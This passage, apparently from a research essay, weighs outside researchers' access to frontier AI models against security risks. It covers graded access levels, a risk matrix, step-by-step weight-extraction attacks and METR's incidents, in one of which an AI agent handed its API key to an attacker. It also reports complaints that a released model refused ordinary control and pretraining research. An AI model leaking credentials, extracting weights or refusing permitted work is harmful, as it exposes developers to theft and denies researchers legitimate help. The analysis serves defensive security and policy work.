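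This answer is weaker if several developers have models of similar strength, since most of their safety staff could then use models close to the best. It also creates a problem for supporters of access, because if much of the excluded talent works at rival developers, the leader would have to share its model with competitors' employees to benefit from their work. Nardo leaves those employees out of the proposal, partly because of the complications.

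### Released models may be good enough

This objection is at least partly right for most safety research done today. Nardo acknowledges that before Mythos the difference between internal and public models was small enough that waiting a few weeks did little harm. The modelled gap is still modest in June 2028.

Supporters of access can argue that a public model may be less useful than an internal one even when the underlying network is the same. Nardo had not seen safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, but several people replied with complaints about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. One said its safeguards interfered with various kinds of work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned. Someone at Forethought, a research organisation, said they were often blocked while reviewing documents and thinking through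 strategy. Another found that anything involving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, triggered a refusal even for toy models, and suspected a competitive motive.

These are anecdotes from the model's first weeks, and not everyone had the same trouble. One researcher reported using about two million tokens (words or word fragments) on interpretability work with small models without being blocked. Where the complaints are justified, giving vetted researchers a released model with fewer filters would solve the problem. Anthropic already makes exceptions for selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which gives defenders of important software access to Mythos models.

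The objection fails for researchers who want to study an internal model itself. If that model behaves differently from the public one, experiments on the public one won't reveal the difference.

### Better safety research can speed up capabilities

A method for finding faults in training can also help a developer train a stronger model. The Apollo researcher notes that outsiders who catch a broken reward model (the system that scores a model's answers during training) a few days early could save a developer a lot of money. Zvi quotes OpenAI's plan for Goodfire's assessment, which includes debugging training runs and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026) lists the downsides of equal access among the open questions.

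Supporters' strongest reply is that denying safety researchers a developer's best model does little to slow work on capabilities, but does slow research that might make the results safer. The developer's employees already use that model to improve capabilities, with more computing power than most outsiders have. The Apollo researcher adds that developers are better than outsiders at fixing the faults that hurt their products. Outsiders are most useful on problems that developers have less reason to investigate.

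That reply is convincing for tests of deception, but less so for techniques that make models more reliable, because reliable models are also more useful and easier to sell. Outsiders also tend to publish, so their results can help every developer, including careless ones, whereas a company can keep an internal result private. The risk varies by project, and Nardo's very broad list of possible recipients includes evaluators and academic laboratories, but also grantmakers and people trying to develop brain uploads.

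## The case for graded access

If the risk of outside research varies by project, a developer can vary access accordingly. Supporters of graded access want developers to consider what a researcher is trying to find out, how much they trust the researcher, and which safeguards are in place. Supporters accept that some access is dangerous, but argue that a flat refusal is usually stricter than the danger requires.

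### From structured access to research interfaces

Graded access began as an alternative to publishing models. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy, and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around limits on its use.

Shevlane wrote about users in general, and a year later Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to safety researchers, who would get the minimum access their work needed. They proposed a research API with features that commercial ones often lacked, such as output probabilities, flexible fine-tuning and families of related models that differ in size or training. Old versions would stay available after a new release so that other teams could repeat experiments. Access to more sensitive features would depend on how much a researcher was trusted, with confidentiality agreements where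 necessary.

The 12 researchers interviewed disagreed about how far graded access could go. One thought a team could map parts of a network without seeing the numbers inside it. Another thought any interface that allowed this would reveal a lot about the model's architecture, including how many components it has and how big they are. Researchers who are given confidential information may also be unable to publish results that depend on it.

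### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned the idea into a scale for dangerous-capability evaluations. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to work on it:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sampling before release, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | Topics covered in training, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), how the safeguards work and perform, and the company's assertions about its own test results | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little large-scale risk |
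| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its next word, and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool settings and a detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

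A company doesn't have to offer the same level in every column. A company that worries most about secrets in its documents can share fewer of them and give deeper access to the model. Full internal reports are of little use to an evaluator who has only five days to read them. But such trades have limits, because some faults, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, are very hard to find without white-box access, however much documentation the evaluator has.

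Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was "clearly within reach" in January 2026. They called AL3 experimental because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They found no company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, but OpenAI's agreements of that November go further.

The levels measure depth of access, which is a poor guide to its danger. AL1 already includes a helpful-only model with its filters off, and the cyber tests that went wrong at Irregular required no deeper access. A team that reads the activations of a model with no tools is at AL3, yet could hardly cause such an accident.

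### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) start from the risks instead. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations, involving 39 experts in all. The workshops included evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers, among others.

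The resulting matrix rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker cause each kind of harm. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably but isn't the main mechanism, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash means the combination doesn't apply.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Rebuilding from know-how | Tampering | Safeguard bypass | Harmful use | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Lingering access |
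|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
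| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk. But every kind of access carries some risk. For example, someone with query access can train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

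The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and expert judgement, and the report calls them indicative. They describe how useful a kind of access would be to an attacker, but not how likely an attack is, so they can't show the marginal risk of admitting a particular researcher. The matrix works better as a checklist, because for most of the harms the report lists technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns each to the developer alone or to both parties.

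The report also borrows the AL1 to AL3 labels but defines them differently. It puts raw chain of thought and system prompts at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. Its AL3 includes the weights, while Charnock and colleagues describe white-box access through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree on "AL3" and mean different things, which is awkward because the report's first proposal is a common vocabulary.

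### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice commits signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they should get adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and chains of thought. A company is exempt if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

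The code also requires evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. A separate commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. Developers must meet both commitments, and the word "adequate" leaves them plenty of room to decide how.

Charnock and colleagues try to reduce that leeway by matching AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This mapping is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others are possible.

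*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, so it binds only the companies that sign it. Its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list. Companies that don't sign still have duties under the Act but must show compliance in other ways. Signatories must get their models evaluated, but this gives no particular researcher a right to be the evaluator, and it doesn't provide access for someone who wants to use the model to do research.

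### One request under both frameworks

Suppose a nonprofit asks for an unreleased model for eight weeks of alignment experiments. That is about 40 business days, long enough for any of the three levels. The level the nonprofit needs depends on what the experiments involve.

The team might want the model to write code and analyse results while the team studies a different, open-weight model. It would then need only sampling access with safeguards on, which is less than AL1, because it has no use for checkpoints or a helpful-only version. The main concerns in the RUSI matrix are attempts to bypass the safeguards and, to a lesser extent, distillation. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting the interface to the agreed task, reviewing query patterns and banning the logging of outputs for distillation.

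These controls suit short evaluations better than open-ended research. A research team that runs thousands of experiments a day can look a lot like someone copying the model, and it has to keep the model's outputs to check its results. The team and the developer would need to agree beforehand on how much the team may use the model and how it will store and eventually delete the outputs. If the model can run code, the developer would presumably also cut it off from the internet, as Anthropic now does for outside cyber tests.

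The team may instead want to know whether the unreleased model's safety training survives further training. Testing this requires fine-tuning, and therefore AL2. Such a request is likely, since many of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample involved fine-tuning. The nonprofit wouldn't necessarily need AL2 information as well, but it would need to know how the developer's fine-tuning procedure works to interpret the results.

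RUSI's framework counts fine-tuning as changing the model's internals, with high ratings for tampering, safeguard bypass, harmful use and lingering access. Several safeguards follow from its list of controls:

- The developer runs the fine-tuning in a sandbox, an environment isolated from its other systems.
- The nonprofit passes a security assessment first, and its staff log in with hardware keys.
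- Their accounts expire automatically at the end of the eighth week.
- The contract requires the nonprofit to report any dangerous capability it discovers within a set number of hours.

Oddly, the list omits tampering, which the matrix rates as a high risk for this kind of access. Giving the nonprofit a separate copy of the model would remove most of that risk. Hurel and colleagues worry about tampering because a change to the model persists and affects all later users, but nobody else would use the nonprofit's copy, and the developer could delete it at the end.

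Third, the team may want to search the model's activations for signs of deception. This is AL3 access, and the matrix rates the theft risk of reading internals as high. But that row also covers reading the weights. If the developer runs the team's probes itself and returns only the results, the team never holds anything it could use to run the model, so the rating overstates the risk.

In all three cases the developer has to keep one version of the model running for eight weeks. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release. The nonprofit could still do good research on a version the developer has since replaced, but only if that version stays available until the experiments end.

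### Government institutes as outsiders

A government institute is an outside evaluator that can draw on the state's security arrangements, including official staff vetting and legal penalties for officials who leak. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

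Developers have trusted both institutes with sensitive material. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes access to several versions of their safety classifiers, with details such as how the safeguards were built and their known weaknesses. That information would be very useful to an attacker, so the companies evidently share sensitive material when they trust the recipient's security. However, official status didn't get AISI more time, since it was one of the evaluators that had so little with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also didn't prevent the containment failure during AISI's own cyber test in July 2026.

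Independent researchers gain little directly from government institutes' access to models. The institutes use it to answer their governments' questions, and in 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including hidden flaws in adversaries' AI systems. An academic who wants to know how deception develops during training still has no model to study.

An institute could help more by acting as an intermediary. Bucknall and Trager suggested that a trusted third party stand between developers and researchers and enforce the security rules. A government institute already has some of the necessary expertise, but it would need the developers' consent and a mandate to support other people's projects. Researchers might also dislike having a government decide which safety questions they can study. Bucknall and Trager warn that an intermediary could make the field harder to enter or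 concentrate power in the leading companies.

### Who assigns the level

Both 2026 frameworks leave this decision largely to the developer. Charnock and colleagues describe what a company might disclose depending on whether it prioritizes security or accurate evaluations. Hurel and colleagues expect developers to consult the matrix when a request arrives, and note that access decisions remain ad hoc. Anthropic already sorts its evaluators into three tiers that it designed itself.

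Bucknall and Trager had gone further in 2023, suggesting that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh the costs and benefits of each project. They admitted that a tiered system would raise hard questions about who belongs in which tier, what counts as research and how to decide fairly.

A scale of levels also doesn't settle which level to start from. The Frontier Model Forum starts from the minimum an assessor needs, and Apollo starts from what the company's own evaluators have. Both could use the same three levels, but under the Forum's rule an outside assessor would have to prove that it needs fine-tuning, while under Apollo's the developer would have to prove that the assessor doesn't. Neither side can easily prove this before the research is done, so the starting point may well decide whether the assessor gets fine-tuning access. The summary page for RUSI's *Developing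 a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, but leaves open who decides which evaluations are safety-critical.

Grading makes the dispute more specific. Under either framework, a developer that refuses access on security grounds has to say which operation it is refusing, what could go wrong and why the available controls aren't enough, and an independent security engineer can check the answer. If a project needs only sampling from a model with its safeguards on, the remaining objections are mostly about distillation, release timing, computing capacity and staff time. Charnock and colleagues take staff time seriously because companies may have few people who can build the safeguards, and those people may be busy. A developer could solve that problem by hiring, or by charging researchers for the work. But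 if it still refuses, neither framework gives the researcher anyone to appeal to.

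## Does research access make theft of model weights more likely?

A developer that refuses access for fear of theft assumes that a researcher, or a thief using the researcher's account, could use that access to reach the files that hold the weights. This looks very unlikely if the researcher can only sample from the model or fine-tune it through an interface. It's more plausible if the researcher can read the model's raw activations. Researchers who receive a copy of the model already have the weights, and at least one such copy has leaked.

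### How someone would steal the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods that could help an attacker steal a model's weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and looked for real attacks that used each method. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the methods against some target.

A theft would usually combine several methods of attack. An attacker might trick an employee into giving up a password, use that account to reach more sensitive systems, find a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and then send the file out of the company. RAND's list of methods includes stolen credentials, bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and vendors with access to information. Some of these would also work on an outside researcher.

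Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large. RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models took up terabytes of storage, and expected them to grow. For example, a one-terabyte file takes about twelve days to transfer at one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. A developer can therefore make theft much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

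RAND sorts defences into five security levels, according to the attackers they can probably stop. Each level includes the protections of those below it:

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, only the permissions each person needs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, logs of all sensitive actions |
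| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with authorised access, an interface to the weights that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

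In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the higher ones. Some believed SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others believed no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

The level 3 rating for the leading companies in *Closing the AI Security Gap* is one outside author's estimate. RAND is more cautious in a later report on algorithmic secrets, writing only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels.

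The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters a lot for outside researchers. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. A developer at SL2 can't reliably stop its own employees, or a dishonest outsider with the same access, from taking the weights. A developer at SL3 has already built an interface that lets people work with the weights but makes them hard to copy, and it could have outside researchers use the same interface.

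RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people a developer should authorise to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number is very small, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself thinks a well-designed interface removes much of the conflict between security and productivity, because thousands of people can use a model through it even if only a few can copy the weights.

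### Which access comes near the weights

Sampling from a model doesn't help a researcher, or a thief with the researcher's login, reach the files that hold the weights. The same is true of sampling from training checkpoints or helpful-only versions and of reading the raw chain of thought, although these kinds of access can make a stolen login more dangerous.

Hurel and colleagues nevertheless rate query access as a medium risk for model theft because their definition of theft includes distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The rating is therefore not evidence that query access helps anyone steal a model's weights.

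Sampling becomes riskier if the model can run code. RAND's list includes attacks in which a prompt causes the system to execute an attacker's code, which might then reach more sensitive machines from the model's working environment. The Irregular incidents show that a test environment can have unintended connections. The risk depends on how well the developer isolates the model's environment, and it is not limited to outside access, since the developer's own employees also run capable agents.

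A researcher who fine-tunes a model through an interface doesn't hold the weights. But fine-tuning gives the developer another version to protect, and one of the 38 attack methods RAND lists is to target extra copies with weaker protection. The developer should guard the fine-tuned version as carefully as the original, or delete it when the project ends.

Raw activations are a different matter. Much of a neural network consists of steps in which the network multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce another list, y:

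y = Wx

A researcher who can read both x and y for enough inputs can work out W. If x contains d numbers, then d independent examples are enough in principle. The researcher puts the inputs side by side in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, and calculates:

W = YX⁻¹

In practice, rounding makes the answer less exact, but more examples can compensate. A researcher who could read the raw numbers before and after every such step could reconstruct a large part of the model.

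The developer has two good defences against a researcher reconstructing the model from its activations. It can withhold the activations and return only the results of the researcher's probes, as Bucknall and Trager suggested. It can also cap how much data the researcher takes out. Reconstructing the whole model would require roughly as much data as the weights contain, so a researcher limited to a few gigabytes could recover only a small part of a terabyte model.

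Handing over the weights removes all of these protections. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and someone then put the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on inadequate protections as well as human and technical error, noting that Meta hadn't restricted access to the underlying model. RAND's report refers to at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing coverage of LLaMA and of a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive blamed its model's leak on an employee of an early-access customer.

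In both cases, the leak came from outside the developer. These leaks are the best historical evidence for withholding models, but specifically for not giving outsiders a copy of the weights. They would not have happened in the same way if the recipients had only been able to send prompts. Neither Apollo's list of minimum access nor Charnock and colleagues' AL3 includes a copy of the weights.

### Recovering one layer through an interface

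One known method extracts some of a commercial model's weights by sending it queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it to recover the last layer of several OpenAI models through the company's ordinary customer interface.

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. If h is the internal state, a list of d numbers, and the vocabulary has V entries, then the scores are

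z = Wh

where W is a matrix with V rows and d columns. V is usually much larger than d. A model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 entries and an internal state of only 2,000 numbers. The 50,000 scores therefore can't vary freely, because the model calculates all of them from the same 2,000 numbers.

The attack uses this fact in three steps:

1. The attacker sends the model more than d different prompts and collects the full list of scores for each.
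2. The attacker puts these lists together in a large matrix and counts how many of them are truly independent of one another. The answer is d, the width of the model, which developers often keep secret.
3. The same calculation (a singular value decomposition) gives the attacker WG, the last layer multiplied by an unknown d-by-d matrix G. The attacker then has the layer except for a choice of coordinates.

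OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the few most likely words, not the full list of scores, but it also let customers add a bias that made chosen words more likely. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list by using the bias to push different words to the top and then correcting for it.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reports recovering the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, which showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used model, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for example, stopped the bias setting from affecting the probabilities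 its interface returns.

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, it has about 618 million of 175 billion parameters, or 0.35%. The attack also doesn't extend easily to the rest of the network, because more than a single multiplication separates the earlier layers from the output. An attacker learns something about the architecture but can't run the model.

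A research interface could undo some of the companies' fixes, though. Charnock and colleagues' AL2 includes log-probabilities and control over how the model picks its next word, which could give researchers the combination that made the attack cheap. To reduce this risk, a developer could offer each feature separately, add a little noise to the probabilities or watch for the attack's query pattern. Someone may also find a stronger attack. Most of RAND's experts agreed that they were very uncertain about how feasible AI-specific attacks are now and will become. This uncertainty is a good reason to monitor research interfaces, but not to refuse ordinary sampling, which millions of customers already have for public models.

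### How much risk a group of outsiders adds

A simple calculation helps separate the number of outsiders from how risky each one is. All its inputs are invented, because nobody has published a measured chance that a theft will happen through a given employee.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 insiders, and each has a 0.01% chance per year of being the route by which someone steals the weights. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Now the developer gives access to 50 outsiders:

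| People with access | Chance of theft per year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 insiders | 9.5% |
| 1,000 insiders and 50 outsiders, each a tenth as risky | 9.6% |
| 1,000 insiders and 50 outsiders, each equally risky | 10.0% |
| 1,000 insiders and 50 outsiders, each ten times as risky | 13.9% |

More generally, with N insiders who each carry a risk p, and n outsiders who are each k times as risky, the total is

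1 − (1 − p)ᴺ(1 − kp)ⁿ

If each of N insiders has a small probability p of being the source of a theft, and each of n outside researchers is k times as risky, the overall chance of theft depends almost entirely on p(N + kn). Fifty outsiders who are each ten times as risky as an insider add as much risk as 500 more insiders, and fifty who are a tenth as risky add as much as five.

The two sides should therefore be arguing about the value of k, which depends on how secure and trustworthy the outsiders are compared with employees, and on whether their access gives them any route to the weights. A small nonprofit may well have worse security than a frontier developer, which raises k. But if its researchers can only send prompts, while many employees work on systems that hold the weights, k could still be far below one.

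Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks a developer could arrange outside access so that the actual risk didn't rise much, provided that far fewer outsiders than employees had access, perhaps a fifth as many. With the invented figures, that means 200 outsiders. If each is as risky as an employee, the yearly chance of theft rises from 9.5% to 11.3%, which a security team might reasonably not consider a small increase. If each is a tenth as risky, it rises only to 9.7%. Greenblatt's argument therefore depends on how the developer arranges access as well as on how many outsiders receive it.

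He also expects the arrangement to become easier as models become more dangerous, because developers will want to rely less on trusting their employees and will build internal systems that remain safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. Those systems could then serve outsiders with little extra work. He concedes that a fine-tuning interface might still leak some intellectual property and make misuse easier, and that developers may not offer one.

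Giving outsiders access to the weights raises the risk of theft proportionally more when few staff have that access. If a company follows the strictest of RAND's experts and lets only 30 people reach the weights, the same invented risk per person gives a 0.3% yearly chance of theft. Adding 50 outsiders with the same access and the same risk would bring it to 0.8%. The increase is still about half a percentage point, but the risk more than doubles. A company that has worked hard to reduce its own staff's access, as Anthropic did in 2026, therefore has good reason to resist giving that access to outsiders, but much less reason to resist giving them the restricted interface that most of its staff now use.

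The weakest assumption here is that each person's chance of being compromised is independent. A state that has decided to steal a particular model will look for the easiest way in rather than attack people at random. Adding outsiders may make almost no difference if they are all harder to exploit than the weakest employee or supplier, but it may make a great deal of difference if one of them is the easiest way in, however small the group. RAND makes the related point that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defences elsewhere. A developer should therefore check each outside organisation it admits rather than rely on an average.

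### METR's precautions and its two security incidents

METR's security practices are the best documented of any outside evaluator's. METR has had access to unreleased models from several developers, and in February 2026 it published an outline of its precautions. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers working on an evaluation are given details of the unreleased model, including which company made it, and only they can send it prompts or read its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even among themselves.

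New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses. Staff log in with phishing-resistant authentication, most services accept only approved devices, and only approved programs can run on METR's computers. Outside security experts advise METR, which tests its systems at least once a year.

These precautions are serious for a nonprofit, but they didn't prevent two incidents that spring, which METR (2026) described in a post on 31 August. In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A bug silently switched off the login page, exposing the app to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key (the credential for using a developer's models), and the agent provided it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used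 about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. METR's internal barriers therefore limited the damage from one careless set-up to access that a paying customer could have bought. But the theft went unnoticed for a long time, because METR's evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce strange errors, so the extra traffic didn't stand out. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

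A similar theft of a key for an unreleased model would be much worse, because the thief might have three weeks with a model that lacked the usual safeguards. Revoking the key would still end the access. Developers can also reduce this risk, because they run the servers and can see the traffic. RAND's SL3 already includes automated detection of unusual activity and usage limits for each set of credentials.

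In May attackers targeted METR more deliberately, using AI agents to search for weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sending phishing messages to staff. Someone told METR that the attackers appeared to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only data about public models, but someone had mistakenly added some outputs from sensitive models.

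An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had interacted incidentally with the same system, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any private data. METR and its security consultants investigated both incidents and concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information. METR had the most to lose from a different conclusion, though it also volunteered many embarrassing details.

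METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. It has also tightened its rules on keeping METR credentials on personal machines, a practice the February precautions evidently hadn't prevented.

Hurel and colleagues describe how an incident like these could become more serious. They arrange attacks by the depth of access involved and the attacker's skill, from accidental exposure to tampering and theft. An attacker can use a stolen login, or an account that someone forgot to close, to gain further privileges and move from shallow to deep access. One of their examples is a 2025 attack on Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers stole Drift's access tokens, used them to copy data from those companies and searched it for more credentials.

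None of the incidents METR describes went that far. The March thief had a key to the developer's public interface, and there is no report that the thief tried to use it to get into the developer's own network. A login to a developer's internal systems, which an embedded evaluator might have, would be a better starting point for an attack like the one on Drift.

The reported use of Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 shouldn't count for or against outsiders, because Anthropic did not confirm the access. Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg account in which the company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

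### The developers' own record

Outside researchers' security matters only relative to that of the developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both had security failures. Neither company is known to have had a frontier model's weights stolen. But RAND warns that well-resourced attackers often go undetected for years, so the lack of publicly known thefts is weaker evidence of good security than it seems, for both evaluators and developers.

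Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Taken at face value, these scores would seriously weaken the case of developers who doubt outsiders' security.

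But the score measures disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for each of three safeguards shown in its own public documents up to the end of 2024: cybersecurity practices for model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about such safeguards can be legitimate.

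The average also includes companies with few or no valuable weights to protect, such as Salesforce and Palantir. Meta scored zero too, but it had published the weights of its flagship model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three, and only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-risk programme.

The paper's results section gives a different average, 22.9%, but that figure can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none got full marks, so together they could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%. The individual scores add up to 8 points, which rounds to the 17% in the abstract.

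The study is also nearly two years out of date, and Anthropic's account of its 2026 security drive is much more detailed than anything the rubric required. The study does show that outsiders had very little public information to check developers' claims about weight security. Wang and colleagues think companies could disclose more without weakening their defences, since at least one company had done so for each of the three questions.

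Developers could usefully disclose roughly how many people can copy the weights and how many can only use the model through a restricted interface. A researcher who asks to join the second, larger group is asking for access the developer already gives many of its employees. If the developer still refuses because of theft, it should be able to explain why the interface would stop an employee from stealing the weights but not the researcher.

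## How research access could leak algorithmic secrets

Researchers can learn how a developer built a model even if the interface they use keeps them away from the weights. A researcher who only sends prompts will learn little about this, but one who reads training logs or talks to engineers could learn an algorithmic secret in an afternoon. In 2026 OpenAI suspected some of its employees of passing model designs to an outside safety researcher, and it dismissed three of them after an investigation. It has not published evidence that a leak took place.

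### Why secrets are harder to guard than weights

Limiting how much data leaves a developer's servers can slow the theft of weights, but it doesn't protect an instruction such as "run these layers twice before producing each word", which fits in a text message. A person can also remember it, leaving no copied file for the security team to find. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record which files an evaluator opened. These would help investigate stolen documents, but they can't show what someone remembered and later told someone else.

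Outside researchers may reveal secrets unintentionally, because a confidentiality agreement can't make them forget what they have learned. For example, an evaluator who has watched a training method fail at one company might look sceptical when engineers at another propose it. Even that hint could be useful, since knowing what doesn't work saves a developer money.

Losing a secret is less serious than losing weights in some ways. A thief with the weights can run the model after renting enough chips, whereas a training recipe is useful only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers for a large training run. Rival developers and some states have these resources, but most criminals don't. A secret also loses value as other companies discover it too. Sometimes the general idea is already public and rivals lack only confirmation that it works at scale. For example, academics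 had experimented for years with networks that reuse their layers before OpenAI reportedly built the technique into Astra.

### What each form of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues think it unlikely that outside evaluators would leak proprietary information, but they list several ways it could happen, including working out a model's dimensions from its log-probabilities. The other kinds of access also give a skilled researcher clues to a developer's methods:

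| Access | What it could reveal about methods | How the developer could limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The time taken per word and the length of answers, which hint at size and design | Very little, since customers can measure the same things after release |
| Raw chain of thought | Habits of reasoning that training rewarded | Let researchers read it on the developer's servers and restrict bulk export |
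| Log-probabilities | The model's width, and how well it predicts text | Round the numbers, or return only a test's final score |
| Fine-tuning | How fast the model learns from new data, and which training methods the developer's tools support | Return the tuned model's answers but not the training measurements |
| Activations | The number and size of the layers, and whether the model reuses them | Run the researcher's probes and return only the results |
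| Training logs | The data mixture, the size of the run, and what went wrong | Provide extracts that cover the safety question |
| Source code | The architecture and training method themselves | Show only the relevant files |
| Conversations with staff | Why the company chose a method, what it tried first and what it plans next | Agree on topics beforehand, which is hard to enforce |

Logs, code and conversations are the most revealing because they can contain explicit descriptions of the methods. A researcher with the other kinds of access has to infer the methods from the model's behaviour, and those inferences may be incomplete or wrong.

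Even a single number can be sensitive. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. An evaluator who receives log-probabilities can calculate this for any text. With access to the base model, which has finished pretraining but not the later stages, the evaluator would have a rough measure of how good the developer's pretraining is.

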